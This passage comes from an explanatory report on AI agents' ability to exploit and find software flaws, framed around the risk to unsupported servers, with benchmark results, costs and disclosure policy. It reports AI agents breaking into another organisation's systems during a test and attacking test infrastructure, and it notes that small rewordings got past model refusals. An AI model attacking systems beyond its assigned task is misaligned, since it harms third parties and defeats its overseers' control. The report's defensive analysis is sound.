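The agents that Liu and colleagues tested in 2025 were bad at attacks that required moving through several machines. They could take over the first server but then failed to find or reach the next one.

### Acting after entry

Automated attacks have long been able to follow a break-in with a fixed routine, such as installing malware. Going further usually took a person to look around and decide what was worth pursuing, as the Equifax attackers did with the passwords they found. An agent can also do this kind of work. It can read the files on a server, recognise a password and try it on other machines.

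Multi-step attacks take persistence, and attackers can now get more of it by paying for computing power. The AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a company network. The models got further when they could use more computing power, and the gains did not level off in the range tested.

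Newer models can complete much harder attacks. In the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models broke into a simulated network in every completed run without human help. The network had stronger security than the institute's earlier ones, and its builders had not deliberately left a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching, and a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

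Even with those advantages, the result means that a forgotten server can pose a greater risk to its owner. A server with nothing valuable on it may still be connected to machines that do hold something valuable, and an attacker may no longer need a skilled person to spend days finding a way between them.

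## How often do agents produce working exploits in tests?

Published success rates range from 0% to 100%, partly because the tests differ. Some researchers give the agent only a description of the flaw, while others add the patch or an input that crashes the program. Some count a crash as a success, while others count only an exploit that runs code on the target. The models have also improved so fast that a rate from 2024 is a poor guide to what agents can do in 2026.

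### Known flaws in web software

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first experiments, a small test of a GPT-4 agent on 15 known flaws. The agent exploited 87% of them when given their published descriptions, but only 7% without. GPT-4 could often turn a description into an attack but could rarely find the flaw itself. The 87% figure is the relevant one for known flaws on an old server, because anyone attacking a disclosed flaw has its description.

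The result may overstate GPT-4's ability. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* that people had to judge some outcomes by hand and that the agent could search the web. The agent may have found published instructions for some of the flaws instead of working out the attack.

Scores on CVE-Bench, the set of 40 critical flaws in web applications, have risen sharply since then. An agent passes a task if it achieves any of eight harmful results, such as reading protected files or gaining higher privileges. Sajadi and colleagues' agents, which used GPT-4o, exploited only four of the 40 flaws without help. OpenAI tested its models on 34 of the tasks without giving them a description or the source code, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence. The AI Track's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.2-Codex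 with Enhanced Cybersecurity Capabilities* reports that GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model from December 2025, scored 87%. GPT-4 also scored 87% in 2024, but on different flaws and with descriptions of them. By September 2026 OpenAI had stopped using CVE-Bench because its models' scores were too close to the maximum, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

CVE-Bench is more relevant to old servers than many harder tests because its targets are web applications, but it covers only 40 flaws, all of them critical. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger test, on 841 flaws published between June 2024 and May 2025. The system tested, CVE-Genie, divides the work among several agents. Some collect the advisory, patch and source code, and others install the vulnerable version, write an exploit and write a program that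 checks whether the exploit worked. CVE-Genie reproduced 428 of the flaws (51%), in 267 projects and 22 programming languages, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. For comparison, the paper cites an earlier effort in which 43 people spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 memory flaws in Linux, or about ten hours on each.

The 51% is not the share of flaws that would let an agent take over a server. In the paper's main example, the exploit only makes a program fail, and the advisory already contained a demonstration. The study does show that agents can work through hundreds of disclosures for a few dollars each. The system's design mattered a good deal, since OpenAI's o3 model could not complete the whole process for any flaw when it worked alone.

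In *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, agents had reasonable success with flaws in simple libraries but consistently failed with services that need several components running together. Researchers tried 20 agent systems on three flaws and then ran the best three systems on 80 flaws. Performance fell by more than a third when the agents had incomplete login details. The projects were fairly small because the researchers left out any larger than 30 megabytes.

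An attacker would avoid some of this difficulty, because the owner of a live server has already installed the vulnerable software, which the agents had to do themselves in the full version of the task. Logins are a real obstacle, though. GPT-5.2-Codex's score on CVE-Bench, about two months later, suggests that newer models cope better with complete web applications. Anthropic also quotes XBOW, which sells automated security testing, as calling Claude Mythos Preview a "significant step up over all existing models" on XBOW's own test of web exploits. Neither result separates out the flaws behind a login, so it is unclear how much logins still hinder newer models.

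### From a crash to control of the machine

Scores drop sharply when a crash no longer counts as success. Pu and colleagues tested an agent that worked from Linux kernel patches, and counted any kernel crash as a success unless the agent had cheated. Repeated runs raised the agent's success rate from 56% to 64%. All 100 flaws were known to be exploitable because they came from a Google programme that rewards researchers for demonstrating kernel exploits.

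*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could go beyond crashing the kernel and gain a specific kind of control over it, such as writing a chosen value to a chosen place in memory. Attackers combine these kinds of control to build a full exploit. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, performed best. Given a description and the patch, it completed 14 of 25 Linux tasks and one of 20 Windows tasks. When it also had a reference demonstration of the flaw, it completed 23 Linux tasks and eight Windows tasks. Agents often reached the flaw and crashed the kernel but couldn't turn the crash into control.

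The agents could read the source code of Linux but not of Windows, and they had different tools and time limits for each, so the gap in results doesn't show that Windows is harder to attack.

The largest test, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), requires a complete exploit. It covers 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine) and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent starts with the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but no patch. It then has two hours to run unauthorized code on the target and retrieve a secret value. Another model checks whether the exploit used the intended flaw.

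With the usual defences against memory attacks switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws (17%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%). GPT-5.4 succeeded on 54, and no other model succeeded on more than 15.

These percentages understate the models' ability, because some of the flaws can't be exploited. The benchmark's makers told Epoch AI that they think 60–70% of the flaws allow an attacker to run code in the default setting. If so, Mythos Preview exploited 25–29% of the exploitable flaws.

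The 520 ordinary programs, which include OpenSSL, an encryption library that many servers use, matter most for breaking into a server. Mythos Preview exploited 107 of them, or about one in five. Browser flaws require someone to open a web page. Kernel flaws generally help only attackers who already have some access to the machine, though they can turn that access into full control.

Xiao and colleagues also found that agents crashed systems more often than they gained full control, in tests on Windows kernel flaws. The agents worked from the patches for 21 flaws, without source code. Claude Opus 4.8 crashed the system using 15 of the flaws but never gained full control. Mythos Preview crashed it using 18 and gained full control using eight.

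### How fast the scores have risen

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index. Most of the tests measure how well models write exploits. Scores had been rising fairly steadily since early 2025, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

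Some people had argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI attributes this view partly to tests that had become too easy to show a difference between the two models, and partly to testers using an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

ExploitBench tests agents on 41 flaws in the V8 JavaScript engine, with its main defences on and the patch available to the agent. In May 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues) reported that Mythos Preview had achieved code execution through 21 of the flaws, while the next best model had managed two. By September, GPT-6 Astra had achieved it through all 41, within five attempts at each.

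Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym. OpenAI used a slightly smaller version of the test, with 869 flaws, and limited how much text the model could produce instead of how long it could run. Some of the improvement over GPT-5.5's 13% may therefore come from longer runs. If 60–70% of these flaws are exploitable too, Astra exploited 61–71% of the exploitable ones.

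Newer models have largely overcome several limits of earlier ones, such as a tendency to stop making progress early in a run. When Wang and colleagues extended the time limit to six hours, Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, but Mythos Preview kept producing exploits well past two hours.

Missing source code is also less of an obstacle than it was. OpenAI tested Astra on SRE-Bench, in which a model has to work out how compiled programs function without seeing their source code. Given four attempts, Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks, compared with 68.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The programs were written privately for the test, so the models could not have known them from training. Understanding a program is only part of exploiting it, but it is the part that a lack of source code used to slow down.

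The agents that Liu and colleagues tested in 2025 got stuck after taking over one machine. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which the institute thinks would take a person about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

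### What a working exploit costs

Averages taken over successful runs make exploits look too cheap, because an attacker also pays for the failures. A fairer figure is:

cost per success = average cost per attempt ÷ success rate

Two of the studies published enough data to calculate it.

| Study | Model | Result required | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
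| Pu and colleagues | GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Kernel crash | $4.02 | 56% | $7 |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Code execution | $34.55 | 13.4% | $259 |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Code execution | $25.43 | 6.0% | $423 |
| Wang and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Code execution | $21.76 | 1.7% | $1,303 |
| Wang and colleagues | GLM-5.1 | Code execution | $6.39 | 0.4% | $1,435 |

Of the four models tested on ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 cost the most per attempt but the least per working exploit. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, cost less than a fifth as much as GPT-5.5 per attempt but more than five times as much per working exploit.

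Harder targets cost more. Xiao and colleagues spent about $2,200 on the 18 Windows crashes, or $122 each. The eight exploits that gave Mythos Preview full control cost $15,700, or almost $2,000 each. These figures cover only model use, not the work of finding targets and delivering the exploit.

The cost per success is also falling. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, estimated that it was roughly a third as high for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per unit of text.

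### Exploits the model already knew

A model's training data may include a description of a flaw, or even a finished exploit for it. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw. It then recalled a different V8 flaw, disclosed later, and used it to run code. OpenAI concluded that Astra's perfect score might be inflated.

To check, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 39.0% on this version. Harder flaws could explain some of the drop from 100%, but memory probably explains part of it.

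Memorized training data cannot explain all the high scores. Xiao and colleagues chose Windows flaws that became public after all their models' training cutoffs. Pu and colleagues' agent reproduced more than half of the kernel flaws reported after its model's cutoff.

Memorised exploits spoil a test for researchers, but they are a real danger to the owner of an old server, whose flaws may be old enough to appear in the models' training data. For example, *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a simulation of the 2017 Equifax breach, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 stole all the simulated personal data using only standard, freely available tools. The model recognised the published flaw immediately and wrote a working exploit on its first try, without looking anything up.

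Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on only a minority of the networks in that evaluation, and the result is weak evidence of how it would perform on flaws without a public exploit. Attackers had an exploit for the Equifax flaw within days of its disclosure. The model replaced the person who would have chosen the exploit, adapted it and searched for the data. For a server last updated years ago, a model's score on known flaws may be a better guide to the risk than its score on new ones.

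### Hints and false successes

Many tests give the agent information that an attacker might not have. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, providing the reference demonstration raised the best result from 15 of 45 tasks to 31. ExploitGym supplies an input that triggers the flaw, so the agent can skip a step that took Xiao and colleagues' models up to several hours. Attackers sometimes have the same help, since security researchers often publish a demonstration that only crashes the program. Scores with such hints are therefore realistic for some known flaws but too high for flaws described only in a vague advisory.

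A lenient test of success can also inflate the score. Chen and colleagues, most of whom work at the network-equipment company Cisco, compared 17 models by having another model grade the exploits they wrote on eight criteria. Nobody ran the exploits. An exploit that looks convincing but doesn't work could get a good grade, so the comparison is weak evidence of how often the exploits would have worked.

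The better tests require proof that an exploit worked. In Xiao and colleagues' Firefox experiment, the exploit had to read a random secret from a file it should not have been able to reach. It also had to fail on the patched version, which showed that it used the right flaw.

Strict scoring can also understate the danger. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret in 226 of the ExploitGym tasks, but in 69 of them it used a flaw other than the intended one. GPT-5.5 retrieved the secret in 210 tasks and used a different flaw in 90 of them. In most of these cases, the agent had found a more useful flaw near the intended one. Wang and colleagues counted these as failures so that they could compare the models on the same flaws, but the other flaw would serve an attacker just as well.

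Some agents also try to get around the test itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions an incident in which agents running ExploitGym broke into another organisation's systems. Afterwards, OpenAI used the hardest tasks to check whether its models would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing the assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards off, attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Cheating like this can inflate an agent's score, but it also shows some ability to attack systems that nobody had set up as test targets.

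The result of a single run depends a lot on luck. Jang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 five times on the same 25 Linux tasks, giving it the reference demonstration each time. It solved between eight and 13 tasks per run, but solved 21 of the 25 at least once. Xiao and colleagues ran three models 50 times on each of 18 Firefox flaws. Mythos Preview produced the right crash every time for seven of the flaws, while Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.6 did so for only one. An attacker who can practise on a copy of the software needs only one success, so the share of flaws solved at least once is often more worrying than the share solved in a single run.

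### Targets that don't defend themselves

Operating systems and compilers have built-in defences that make memory errors harder to exploit. One loads programs at unpredictable addresses, so an attacker doesn't know where anything is in memory. When Wang and colleagues switched these defences on and reran the successful tasks, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45, GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21, and GPT-5.4's from 54 to 3. The other models' successes fell to zero.

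An old server probably has at least some of these defences. They help protect against memory errors, but not against other kinds of flaw, such as the 2021 Apache path traversal.

FrontierCyber is the closest to a test on real targets, as it uses current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, and Astra had no success against fully hardened targets. Most of the systems Astra failed to break into were presumably more secure than a server nobody has updated for years, which would give an agent more known flaws to exploit.

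Astra improved much less at avoiding detection, succeeding in 52% of Irregular's evasion tests compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that watches its network closely may therefore still catch an agent that writes excellent exploits.

The AI Security Institute concluded from its undefended simulation that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, vulnerable and weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone gave it access. Many neglected servers are on such networks.

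### Who can use the strongest models

Most of the high scores come from models that the public cannot use in the same way, because researchers usually test them with the safeguards switched off, under special agreements with the companies. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's normal filters back on, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits. The filters stopped it before it had used a single tool in 88% of the tasks. However, the researchers gave it the ordinary instructions and did not try to get round the filters, whereas an attacker would.

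In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Separate filters and monitoring add to this protection. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access for advanced security work, with plans to include more defenders. Anthropic likewise limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

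Refusals alone have blocked exploit requests inconsistently. In early trials by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5 refused more than 82% of requests for exploits, even when the requests used well-known jailbreaks. The newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused fewer than 10% after small changes in wording. These were single requests to a model, so an agent with its own filters might have behaved differently.

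The restrictions matter because access to the strongest models is the main obstacle for people without security training who want a working exploit. According to Anthropic, engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to run code remotely, left it working overnight and had a complete exploit by morning.

Open-weight models remove that obstacle. Their makers publish the trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it without the maker's filters and train it further. The open-weight models in these tests succeeded far less often. GLM-5.1 exploited four of the 898 flaws in ExploitGym. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, completed two of Jang and colleagues' 45 tasks when given a reference demonstration and none without one. Newer open-weight models may do better.

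Further training can also make such a model better at writing exploits. Chen and colleagues trained a small open-weight model on a cleaned-up collection of public exploits, and the quality of its exploits rose by more than 42.5%. Here too, a model graded the exploits and nobody ran them, which weakens the figure. But the training data was public, and a much larger model might learn more from it.

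In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within six to twelve months (November 2026 to May 2027). Until then, attackers without special access have to get past a closed model's safeguards or use a weaker model. That should give some protection against exploits for difficult memory errors, but it gives much less for simple flaws in web applications, some of which GPT-4o could already exploit in 2024.

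## Can AI find new flaws in software that no longer gets fixes?

Finding an unknown flaw used to take so much expert time that few attackers would have done it just to break into an ordinary old server. In 2026, language models found thousands of such flaws, some decades old. Most published searches covered software that still gets fixes, but an old flaw in a current release is often in earlier releases too.

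### Flaws that people missed for decades

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe Anthropic's search of open-source software before it announced the model in April. Many copies of Mythos Preview worked in parallel, each on a different file of a project's source code. They read the code, ran the program to check their suspicions, and reported either a flaw or nothing. Another copy then weeded out trivial reports. Nobody guided the model after the initial request. Three of the flaws it found show how long such mistakes can last:

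| Software | Age of the flaw | What it allowed | Size of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD (operating system) | 27 years | Anyone who could connect to the machine could crash it | 1,000 runs, under $20,000 |
| FFmpeg (video software) | 16 years | A specially made video could crash the program | Several hundred runs, about $10,000 |
| FreeBSD (operating system) | 17 years | Anyone on the internet could take full control of a machine running its NFS file-sharing service | Several hours |

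The costs are for whole searches, which also found several dozen other problems in OpenBSD and further flaws in FFmpeg. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which of the thousand runs would succeed. The OpenBSD search probably cost a few hundred dollars per finding.

The FreeBSD flaw is the most worrying of the three for an internet-facing server, and Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit for it without help. The FFmpeg flaw matters only on servers that process videos from strangers, and Anthropic thought it would be hard to use it to do more than crash the program. It is still a striking find. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem.

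Mythos Preview was less successful at attacking Linux over a network. It found kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the kernel's layered defences stopped it from exploiting any of them, even after several thousand scans. But it could combine flaws to gain full control of the machine from an ordinary user's account. Anthropic ran the model's exploits against fully hardened systems, so an old kernel with fewer defences might be easier to exploit.

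Anthropic chose these examples and sells the model that found them. It also had few to choose from, since software makers had fully patched less than 1% of its findings by then. Many more have become public since. By November, Anthropic had listed flaws in the web server Nginx, the mail server Exim, the database PostgreSQL and the encryption library OpenSSL, all common on servers. It had also listed a path traversal flaw in Joomla, a system for building websites. That flaw could let an attacker run code.

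### Thousands of findings, far fewer fixes

Anthropic continued the search under Project Glasswing, which also gives partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft access to the model so that they can check their own software. A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for open-source software on 2 November:

| Stage | Findings | What the number includes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Everything the models reported |
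| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | About 17% of the candidates |
| Judged to be real | 6,009 | Also flaws that someone had already reported, or that maintainers are unlikely to fix |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 3,225 of these had no outside review |
| Patched | 629 | Fixes released, though owners may not have installed them |

The number of candidates is a poor measure of how many flaws exist. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as every distinct crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it. The total was 23,019 in May, when an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and judged 90.6% to be real flaws, but only 62.4% to be high or critical.

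Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, started from the published CVEs instead and, by mid-2026, had traced only 126 of the 23,019 findings to them (*VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, 2026). Attackers had used one of them, a flaw in the publishing platform Ghost that let outsiders read its database. By 9 November, VulnCheck had counted 442 CVEs, two of them exploited (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026).

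Maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects, had not heard about most of the 23,019 findings, so the gap between that number and 126 does not mean that the rest were false. In May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quoted Anthropic as having reported 1,596 flaws, of which 97 had patches. Some maintainers also fix flaws without requesting a CVE.

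VulnCheck's harshest criticism is that fixes have stalled. In Anthropic's ledger, a public list of the findings it has reported or plans to report, VulnCheck counted only 217 entries marked as fixed, 15 more than in September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's and Anthropic's numbers and found that 629 is the fuller count, because it includes every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, whether or not the maintainer replied to Anthropic. On that measure, the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% in May to 12% in November, which is still low.

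VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real. Its main example is curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Of 34 reports from Anthropic, curl's maintainers had rejected 19 and confirmed six as low-severity flaws, and they still had nine to assess. VulnCheck connects these reports with OSS Scanner, a service Anthropic launched in October to send maintainers findings that no person has checked. If the reports came from OSS Scanner, they do not contradict the 94.2% figure, which covers only findings that outside firms reviewed. But they suggest that the unreviewed majority contains many more false alarms.

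In June, Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking for trust without releasing details. Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint for each finding in the ledger, so outsiders can eventually check that it hasn't altered the details, but they can't yet judge the flaws. Both sides also have commercial interests. Cornelißen points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and that its critical post ends with an advertisement.

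Anthropic had not replied to VulnCheck's November criticism when *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) went to press two days later. Anthropic had already said in October that it did not have enough people to check its findings. On 16 November, Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that some reports of serious flaws had passed their publication deadline, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days before it would publish them. VulnCheck had complained about overdue reports in July, but the announcement did not mention VulnCheck or answer its other points.

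The slow pace of fixes is bad for people who keep their software up to date, but it slightly helps owners of unsupported servers. They will never receive the fix, and its release would show attackers where the flaw is.

### How often attackers use flaws found by AI

Garrity also combined the Anthropic findings with a list of AI-discovered flaws kept by a research group at Berkeley. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws on the combined list, or 1.3%. He compared this with a general rate of 1.4% and concluded that flaws found by AI are no more likely to be exploited than others.

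The comparison is rough. The general rate is the number of flaws added to VulnCheck's KEV list in the first half of 2026 divided by the number of CVEs published in the same months. Some of the added flaws were years old, so 1.4% is not the share of new flaws that attackers used. The count of 14 is also so small that chance alone could put the true rate for AI-found flaws anywhere between about 0.7% and 2.2%.

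The 1.3% will probably rise as attackers exploit more of these flaws and researchers notice more of the attacks. Evidence of an attack can surface months after a flaw becomes public, and The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) notes that the main AI search programmes began only in April and May.

A bigger limitation is that the list contains only flaws that researchers found and made public, so it can't include any that an attacker found with AI and kept secret. The low rate is good evidence that the large number of AI discoveries by defenders did not immediately cause a large number of attacks, but it is almost no evidence about what attackers find for themselves. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's practical gain in finding flaws was less clear than its gain in exploiting them.

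Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports on a study by Google's threat researchers of what attackers could do with flaws disclosed between January 2025 and August 2026. Half of the flaws that AI had probably found lead to remote code execution, compared with 26% of the rest. The AI-found flaws were also more often rated medium risk on Google's own scale (58% against 28%) and less often low risk (39% against 69%). That leaves about 3% of each group rated higher, so there is no sign that AI finds a larger share of the most dangerous flaws.

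Google attributes this to researchers mostly pointing AI at infrastructure and at code that controls permissions, where a mistake is likely to be serious. This seems plausible, since a company that pays for a search will want to start with its most sensitive code. The study also misses many AI discoveries, because CVE records have no standard label for them and cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE. The 50% therefore describes only flaws that people chose to look for and publish, and AI might find less serious flaws overall in software picked at random. But an attacker would also look specifically for flaws that let them run code.

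### Four days at BeyondTrust

An AI research agent called Hacktron found a flaw, CVE-2026-1731, in two BeyondTrust products that let support staff and administrators log in to a company's machines remotely. The flaw let outsiders run commands on the server without logging in. Google saw one group of attackers use it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within seven days. The attackers gained further privileges, stole data and installed malware, including cryptocurrency miners.

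Here AI helped the defenders, since it found the flaw before any known attack. The attackers seem to have learned about it from the disclosure, and Markovic does not say whether they used AI. Many owners can't install a patch within four days, so even a discovery meant to protect them briefly put them in more danger. Attacks this fast are not new, since outsiders got into Equifax in 2017 two days after the notice. But AI can make owners rush to patch more often, because it finds more flaws that attackers would want to exploit.

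### When only the newer version gets a fix

The owner of a supported server can install a patch before attackers exploit a new flaw, but an unsupported server gets no patch and stays exposed until its owner replaces the software or protects it in some other way.

Whether a newly found flaw affects an old server depends first on when the faulty code was written. Apache 2.2.34 came out in 2017, so it could contain a flaw from 2009 but not one from 2020, unless somebody added the newer code later. Carlini and colleagues say that many of the flaws found by the AI model Mythos Preview are ten or twenty years old, and 14 of the 20 flaws that Apache fixed in October 2026 went back to the start of its 2.4 series. Even an old flaw may not affect an old release, which may do the same job with different code or lack the feature altogether.

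If the old release has the flaw, its owner may never find out. Apache, for example, no longer checks whether new flaws affect its 2.2 series, so an owner who searches an advisory for that version will find nothing.

Anthropic says that some maintainers have fixed flaws it found but published no advisory. Attackers don't need one, because they can set an agent to search the old release directly if its source code is still available to download. That search may turn up mistakes that developers removed from newer releases years ago without realising that they were security flaws.

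The totals from Anthropic, VulnCheck and Google do not show how many of the AI-found flaws also exist in unsupported releases, or how many of the attacks hit servers running them. For example, Arakas and colleagues counted more than 3.5 million machines with unsupported versions of Nginx. Anthropic's dashboard includes a serious Nginx flaw, but it does not show how many of those machines have the flaw, or how many use the optional module that contains it. Someone could get a good estimate by testing each published discovery on a range of old releases. Until then, the main evidence that AI discovery endangers unsupported servers is the age of the flaws and how much code the releases share.

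### Software without a maintainer

Abandoned software has no newer version to fix. In early 2026, a few weeks before Anthropic published its findings, a software developer named Alderson asked an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to look for serious flaws in an old web application that still had users but whose developers seemed to have moved on. The first results were mostly false alarms. On a second attempt, Claude found a way to run code on the server and wrote a working exploit within a few minutes.

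Alderson reported the flaw to the project's security address and had received no reply three weeks later. He has not named the application, but he estimates that at least several thousand servers are exposed, based on how its pages look from outside. This is one person's test of one program, so it can't show how common such flaws are. It fits the earlier evidence that even older models could exploit simple flaws in web applications.

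His explanation of the danger is that a program with a few hundred users used to be hardly worth an expert's time to attack or protect. That neglect gave its users some protection, and AI that can search for flaws in minutes removes much of it. Attackers still need a reason to look, though, and they may still prefer popular products because one exploit works on more machines.

The defensive programmes don't cover software that nobody maintains. OSS Scanner is free, but a maintainer has to apply for it and then deal with the results. Project Glasswing also needs someone to read a report and write a patch. Carlini and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a company has bought another firm and no longer supports that firm's application. They advise such companies to decide in advance who would handle it if someone reported a critical flaw. Few owners of an abandoned program could do this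 without hiring a programmer.

### Products without public source code

Many old servers run commercial software whose source code is secret, such as the end-of-life copies of Microsoft's IIS that Shadowserver counted. That secrecy now protects them less, because Mythos Preview can reconstruct plausible source code from a compiled program, look for flaws in the reconstruction, and check them against the original program. Carlini and colleagues say they found flaws in closed-source operating systems and browsers this way, including some that would let an attacker shut down servers remotely. None had a patch at the time, so the team published no details and outsiders could not check the claim.

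Makers can search their own code much more easily, and they have been doing so. The Next Web reports that Oracle patched 1,449 flaws in its July 2026 update, up from 309 a year earlier. Microsoft fixed a record 622 that month and credited AI for the increase. These updates protect customers with supported products, but they also give attackers more clues about flaws in unsupported ones. Unsupported closed products are also harder to patch than old open-source software. When Apache offered a source-code patch for its 2.2 series, owners could apply it by hand, but nobody outside the company can easily do that for a closed product.

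### Shorter deadlines for publishing flaws

People who find a flaw in software usually give its maker a deadline, after which they publish the details. This pressures the maker to fix the flaw. The customary 90-day deadline is getting shorter because of AI.

Google's Project Zero used to allow up to 90 days for a fix and another 30 for users to install it. In November 2026 it dropped the extra 30 days (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). The deadline for a fix will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028. Anthropic is moving faster. For flaws it reports from January 2027, makers will have 30 days to fix those rated high or critical and 45 days to fix the rest. Once a patch exists, Anthropic will wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, down from 45. Unreviewed findings from OSS Scanner are exempt.

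Both organisations argue that secrecy no longer lasts. Silvanovich writes that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so giving users time to install the patch creates "a false sense of secrecy". Anthropic says it is also seeing more cases of different people finding the same flaw. Its scanner and two Google researchers each reported the critical Apache flaw of November 2026. The ledger now contains more than 1,650 duplicates, up from two in September. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that others are finding the flaws first, though some duplicates may be flaws that Claude found twice. VulnCheck had already warned in June that attackers might find some of the flaws in Anthropic's backlog before the maintainers of the affected software heard about them.

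The added risk of a longer deadline depends on how likely an attacker is to rediscover the flaw. If an attacker has a chance *r* of finding it in any given month, the chance that they find it within three months is 1 − (1 − *r*)³. When *r* is 2%, that is about 6%, and waiting 90 days for a careful fix looks reasonable. When *r* is 30%, it is about 66%, and the maker should hurry. Nobody has measured *r* well, but Project Zero and Anthropic both think it has risen.

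Software makers told Project Zero that suddenly shortening the deadline could harm users by exposing flaws before fixes were ready. They also feared that makers would prioritize flaws with deadlines over more serious flaws without them, or would give up on deadlines they could not meet. Project Zero therefore decided to shorten the deadline in stages.

The trade-off is different for unsupported software, because the deadline cannot produce a fix. Under Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, details become public at the deadline even if the maker never issues a patch, so a shorter deadline gives attackers the details sooner. But secrecy would only delay the problem. Even if *r* is only 2% a month, the chance that an attacker finds the flaw within five years is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%, and many unsupported servers stay online longer than five years.

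Both policies allow exceptions, but these suit software that someone will eventually fix. Anthropic will agree to a longer timetable for flaws that are slow to fix, such as those in critical infrastructure. Project Zero will delay publication to help prevent widespread harm, and has done so five times in 12 years. Publication can still help the owner of an unsupported server, who may learn of the danger in time to take the server offline.

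## What have attackers been caught doing with AI?

Some of the best evidence of how attackers use AI agents comes from servers they carelessly left open to anyone on the internet. Security companies found several in 2026. The servers contained scripts, lists of targets and, in one case, a full record of what the agents had tried, including failures that the victims might never have noticed.

### Exploits made from patches

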